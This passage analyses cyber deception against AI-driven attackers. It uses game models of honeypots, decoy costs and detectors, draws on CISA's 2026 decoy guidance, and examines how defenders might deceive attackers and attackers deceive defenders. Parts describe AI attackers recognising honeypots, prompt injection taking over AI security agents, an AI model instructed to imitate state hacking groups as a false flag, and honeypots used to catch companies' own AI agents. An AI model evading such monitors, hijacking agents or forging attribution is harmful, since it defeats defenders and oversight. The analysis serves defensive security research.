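Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with the same probability, independently of each other. The defender fixes the flaws it finds, and the attacker needs to find one that the defender missed.

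| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker finds one the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 62% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 18% |

At first, more searching turns up flaws faster than the defender can rule them all out. Once both sides find nearly every flaw, few remain that only the attacker knows about. The calculation assumes that the defender installs every fix immediately and that no new flaws appear, and neither is true of most companies.

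Decoys might follow a different pattern, because the defender can create more at will, whereas the number of flaws is fixed. Whether extra spending favours the defender depends on how much an attacker must spend to rule out each decoy.

### An argument for the defender

The case that AI attackers make deception favour defenders rests on five premises:

1. An AI attacker must act on what the network reports and cannot check those reports independently.
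2. A decoy costs less to make than to rule out.
3. Contact with a decoy exposes the attacker or delays it.
4. Better detectors will not remove these advantages quickly.
5. Defenders will deploy decoys widely enough to matter.

If all five premises hold, decoys become more valuable as attackers automate more of their work. Each premise holds only in some settings, so the argument supports a narrower conclusion than it first seems to.

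### Checking the network's reports

A defender has complete access to its own systems, while an intruder sees only what it can reach from its foothold. Zeltser (2026), *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, quotes the security researcher David Bianco as saying that attackers "usually operate with imperfect knowledge". This was also true of human intruders, but an automated attacker makes a long series of decisions based on unconfirmed reports before any person looks at them.

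However, some attackers can get information from outside the network. The Stuxnet attackers needed to know how Iran controlled the pressure in its centrifuges, and that knowledge was generally not stored in computers, so they needed spies on the ground. A criminal could bribe an employee for a list of real machines. If the list were right about 95 per cent of the real machines and 95 per cent of the honeypots, it would be a detector with β = 0.95 and α = 0.05. In the running example, the defender would then need 91 honeypots instead of five beside its seven real machines.

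But bribing or spying takes people and time, carries risk, and has to be repeated for every target. An operation that depends on it loses the easy repetition that makes AI attackers attractive. The premise is therefore strongest for automated intrusions into many ordinary networks and weakest for a state that wants one particular target. Even a good list goes out of date if the defender diverts the intruder to a copy.

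### Making decoys and ruling them out

AI can design decoys for a web application for about two dollars, but an attacker can reuse what it learns about a honeypot program and can repeat a weak test until the combined results are strong evidence. The 55/45 test raises an alarm on 55 per cent of decoys and 45 per cent of real machines. If its runs are independent, an attacker that goes from 200 to 400 runs per machine raises the number of honeypots needed beside seven real machines from fewer than 60 to more than 200. If tests are free, the number of honeypots needed has no limit, and extra effort favours the attacker.

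This changes if each test lowers the attacker's payoff even slightly, say by 0.01, as in the earlier stopping problem. Testing 200 honeypots thoroughly would then reduce its payoff substantially. When honeypots are numerous, the attacker's best strategy is to drop a machine the first time alarms outnumber silent results, and to attack only if silent results ever lead by about 33. It abandons four-fifths of the real machines this way, but runs relatively few tests on the honeypots.

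| What a test costs the attacker | Honeypots that deter it, beside seven real machines |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No number is enough |
| 0.01 per run | About 150 |
| 0.01 per run, plus a 1% chance per run of being noticed by a honeypot | 12 |

The last row uses the earlier assumption that being detected is as bad for the attacker as attacking the honeypot. A 1 per cent risk of detection per run reduces the defender's burden more than tenfold. Making a decoy therefore takes fewer resources than ruling one out when testing carries some risk, but far more when an attacker can test from a distance without leaving a trace, as Vetterl and Clayton did. A defender may do better to spend money on making its honeypots detect probes than on buying more honeypots.

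### What contact sets off

Contact with a decoy gives defenders a clear alarm. FDD (2021), a research institute in Washington, points out that defenders can respond to it immediately, without first working out whether it is a breach.

Even an immediate response may come too late if it depends on a person. Zeltser cites a 2025 warning from the research firm Gartner that detection and response "will no longer be enough" against AI-enabled attackers. Gartner instead favoured measures that act before an attack and without waiting for people, including advanced deception.

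Few innocent events set off a decoy's alarm, so a program can act on it more safely than on most other alarms. That makes decoys a natural trigger for automatic defences, such as a router that diverts the intruder to a copy of the application. But companies' own AI agents also set off decoys while doing legitimate work, and some defenders want to catch those agents too. Zeltser cites researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy who call honeypots "a promising and underused measure" for securing them. Since an alarm may come from one of these agents rather than an intruder, the program that responds needs a milder first step than cutting off access.

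Delay is a weaker benefit, but it doesn't require the defender to respond. According to Zeltser, the US Army is working on "agentic deception" that would make AI-assisted attackers waste their computing budgets on unimportant parts of its network. The waste would matter mainly to operators that attack thousands of targets for small gains.

### How fast detectors improve

The evidence on detectors is the least favourable to defenders. In *Rouxii*, AI attackers given a page of instructions recognised nearly every honeypot.

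Defenders can plausibly reply that the page described the published weaknesses of popular honeypot programs, and that AI can now build different decoys for each network, which would leave no common fingerprint. But decoys written by one language model may share patterns that another can learn to spot. The experiments to date have not included an attacker trained against many such decoys, so the premise that detectors won't catch up quickly is still a guess. Defenders should expect their advantage to last only as long as their decoys stay unfamiliar.

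### Whether defenders will use decoys

In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Using Cyber Decoys to Strengthen Detection and Response*, its first guidance on decoys. *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) reports that the 22-page document grew out of discussions with the agency's own threat hunters and penetration testers. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, called decoys a "very low-cost but actually high-fidelity" way to detect intruders. He thought them especially useful to critical infrastructure operators with little money or staff.

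CISA's advice is aimed at intruders who look like staff because they use stolen passwords and administrative tools already on the network. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using* that the agency tells organisations to set up decoys with free tools or security software they already own. It suggests fake administrator passwords, decoy folders on executives' desktops, and a fake file called "Project_Metrics.xlsx" on a monitored drive. A worked scenario shows how a medium-sized water company could choose where to put its decoys and test them.

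The guidance lists three goals for decoys: exposing intruders, imposing costs on them, and drawing them into a controlled environment to study them. CISA treats studying intruders as a later step because it needs isolated machines, good logging and skilled staff who can handle the legal risks. It also requires a clear response procedure for each tripwire.

A handful of fake files and passwords is far too few to deter anyone in the running example, so CISA's advice relies on attackers exposing themselves when they touch a decoy. The advice depends little on the deterrence models and would still make sense if no attacker knew about decoys.

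Zeltser, who has followed several waves of deception products, doubts that the current wave will make decoys standard. He has not seen a major security framework, contract or insurance policy require them. Customers have treated decoys as optional. A Forrester analyst said in 2018 that companies saw deception as "just something else on their network that they have to deal with". In 2021 another analyst listed five leading vendors, and larger companies bought four of them. As a result, some identity and data protection products now include decoy features.

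Zeltser gives several reasons why AI might change this. It finds software flaws faster than companies can fix them, so more intruders will get in, and decoys can reveal an intruder whatever flaw it used. Investors have returned, with Tracebit raising $20 million in March 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre ran trials and found "a compelling case" for wider use. But he thinks the outcome depends on how much attention defenders can spare while AI creates other problems that seem more urgent. He recommends adding decoys to projects that already get attention, such as work on passwords or on controlling AI agents.

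The models suggest another reason for the slow adoption of honeypots. Suppose every company has seven real machines, each adopter adds seven honeypots, and intruders cannot tell adopters from other companies. Intruders withdraw only if there are more than 0.68 honeypots per real machine across all companies, which means just over 68 per cent of companies must adopt them. Above that level, a company without honeypots gets the same payoff of +7 as its neighbours without paying for upkeep, so each company has a reason to leave the expense to others.

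If intruders can tell which companies use honeypots, each of those companies keeps the benefit of its own. But some of the attackers it deters will go to companies without honeypots, so the overall balance between attack and defence may not change much.

### Attackers who deceive the defender

The premises so far all concern what the attacker cannot know, but defenders also cannot be sure which of their users are intruders. *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (Huang and Zhu, 2018) compares a defender facing a stealthy intruder to a blind person competing with a sighted one in a well-lit room. Better intrusion detection is like curing the blindness, and planting honeypots is like turning off the light.

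They reverse the roles of the honeypot game. The hidden type now belongs to the user, who is either legitimate or an attacker. Both kinds of user can ask for higher privileges on the system, and the defender, who sees only the request, permits or restricts it. Huang and Zhu write the payoffs as symbols. With invented numbers in their place, and the defender's payoff first, the game looks like this:

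| | Defender permits | Defender restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate user asks | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| Attacker asks | −10, +10 | +2, −2 |
| Nobody asks | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If every user makes a request and a share a of them are attackers, permitting is better for the defender when 2(1 − a) exceeds 12a, which is true when a is below one seventh, or about 14 per cent. Below that share the defender can permit every request, which also lets the attackers in.

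Above that threshold, the defender refuses requests for higher privileges. Legitimate users then lose by asking, so they stop. That leaves only attackers, who also stop because the defender refuses them. In equilibrium, nobody obtains higher privileges. An attacker that can easily create fake users could therefore make a service useless without breaking into it.

Suppose the defender now has a detector that flags 90 per cent of attackers' requests and 10 per cent of legitimate ones. If attackers make fewer than 1.8 per cent of requests, the defender does best to ignore the detector, because the harm to legitimate users from restricting flagged requests would outweigh the attacks prevented. If attackers make more than that and the defender restricts every flagged request, an attacker loses 0.8 on average by asking. The equilibrium is mixed, as in the honeypot game. Attackers ask just often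 enough to make up 1.8 per cent of requests, and the defender restricts about 93 per cent of flagged requests.

A defender usually faces perhaps one attacker among thousands of users. The attacker in the honeypot game rarely faces such low odds of meeting a decoy, because the defender decides how common decoys are and can make them 40 per cent of the network. The defender therefore needs far stronger evidence to act, and decoys can provide it in the reversed game. Suppose one user in a thousand is an attacker, and 70 per cent of attackers touch a honeypot but only one legitimate user in a thousand does. A user who touches a honeypot is then an attacker with probability 41 per cent, well above the 14 per cent at which restricting the user becomes worthwhile.

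Attackers can also choose how many false signals to send. Suppose investigating a genuine alert saves the defender 98 after the cost of the work, and investigating a fake one wastes 2. By the same G/L rule that gives the number of honeypots, an attacker needs just over 49 fake alerts for each genuine one to make investigation unprofitable. If an AI agent cuts the cost of each investigation from 2 to 0.1, the attacker needs about 1,000. Automation helps the defender here as long as the agent reads the alerts correctly.

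That condition is not safe to assume. The agent reads text that the attacker wrote, and Balassone and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers took control of AI security agents by prompt injection, which Mantis used against attackers. Huang and Zhu mention the sacrificial attack, in which hackers let the defender catch one intrusion so that it believes the danger has passed. An automated defender that closes a case after finding one cause is easy to fool this way.

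Attackers can also abuse honeypots. An intruder that has identified one can deliberately access it from employees' stolen accounts, and a program that locks every account that touches the honeypot will then lock out the company's own staff. CISA stresses that organisations must design decoys so that attackers cannot use them to reach real systems. Automated responses to a decoy's alarm need the same care.

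The symmetry is incomplete, because the defender has a trusted source that the attacker lacks. A company can telephone the employee, ask for a physical key, or inspect the machine, while an intruder that doubts a server has no comparable way to check it. But telephoning takes minutes or hours, and a defender that waits for the answer is too slow against an AI attacker. The defender can reduce this problem by automating only the steps it can undo. If a suspicious user turns out to be innocent, moving their session to a copy of the application loses them some work, while deleting their account may do much more harm. If both sides act at machine speed and neither checks anything outside the network, the advantage goes to the side that can produce false information with fewer resources.

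### Hidden information on both sides

Huang and Zhu then model a case in which the defender does not know whether a user is legitimate and the user does not know which parts of the system are real. They apply the model to a long intrusion into a simulated chemical plant, where both sides update their beliefs at each stage.

The new feature of such games is that each move is also evidence about the player that makes it. In an invented example, half the machines on a network are honeypots, and one visitor in ten is an attacker. Attackers try a forbidden command 80 per cent of the time, and legitimate users do so by accident 5 per cent of the time. Real machines refuse the command 60 per cent of the time, but honeypots refuse it only 10 per cent of the time, because they are meant to let intruders in.

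A single command changes both beliefs:

| | Before the command | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's belief that the visitor is an attacker | 10% | 64% |
| Attacker's belief that the machine is real, if it refuses | 50% | 86% |
| Attacker's belief that the machine is real, if it obeys | 50% | 31% |

At the running example's threshold of 59.5 per cent, the attacker should continue when a machine refuses and leave when it obeys. A good security measure on real machines therefore helps the attacker identify them. The defender can prevent this by making honeypots refuse as often as real machines do, but the honeypots will then admit fewer intruders, and the defender will learn less.

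The attacker faces the same problem in reverse. The command that would tell it most about the machine is one that legitimate users seldom try, so using it could give the attacker away. It can probe more quietly, but then it learns less. Better detectors on both sides make each move more consequential and favour whichever side can learn from moves that the other considers ordinary.

### False flags

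An attacker can also lie about who it is. Exposure hurts an intruder partly because the defender, or a government, may identify it and respond. Investigators usually compare an intrusion's methods with the known habits of hacking groups. To test whether an AI attacker could imitate those habits, Balassone and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to act as one of five state-linked groups, three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. In the ten runs on the company network, 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques it used appeared in MITRE's public profile of the group it was imitating.

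The researchers conclude that the imitation was good enough for investigators to mistake it for the real groups, and that individuals can now operate like state hackers, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. They wrote the agent's instructions from the same public profiles they later compared it with, so a high match shows mainly that the agent followed its instructions. Many techniques are common to several groups, and an investigator would name the wrong group only if the agent matched that group better than the others. The researchers also tested their own company's attack software.

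Their other finding may matter more. Attackers with different instructions tended to converge on similar methods, such as taking over the defender's management tool, a step that is not in any of the group profiles. If many real groups use the same few models, investigators will be able to identify the model from an intrusion's methods but will learn little from them about the operator. They could then attribute fewer attacks correctly even if nobody tried to frame anyone.

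Porter (2016), in *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception*, proposed that analysts get round forged evidence by looking at how large and well organised a group would have to be to run the whole campaign, because that is harder to fake than a tool or a habit. Automation weakens this clue too, since one person with a capable AI attacker can do work that used to need a team. Knowledge of information that is not held on computers, such as the operating details of Iran's centrifuges, remains a better sign of a state's involvement.

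False flags can also weaken deterrence. In the split used earlier, the attacker loses 2 by attacking and another 20 if it is exposed. If half of the 20 came from the risk of identification and punishment, and a convincing false flag removed that risk, the attacker's loss on a honeypot would fall from 22 to 12. The defender would then need nine honeypots instead of five alongside its seven real machines.
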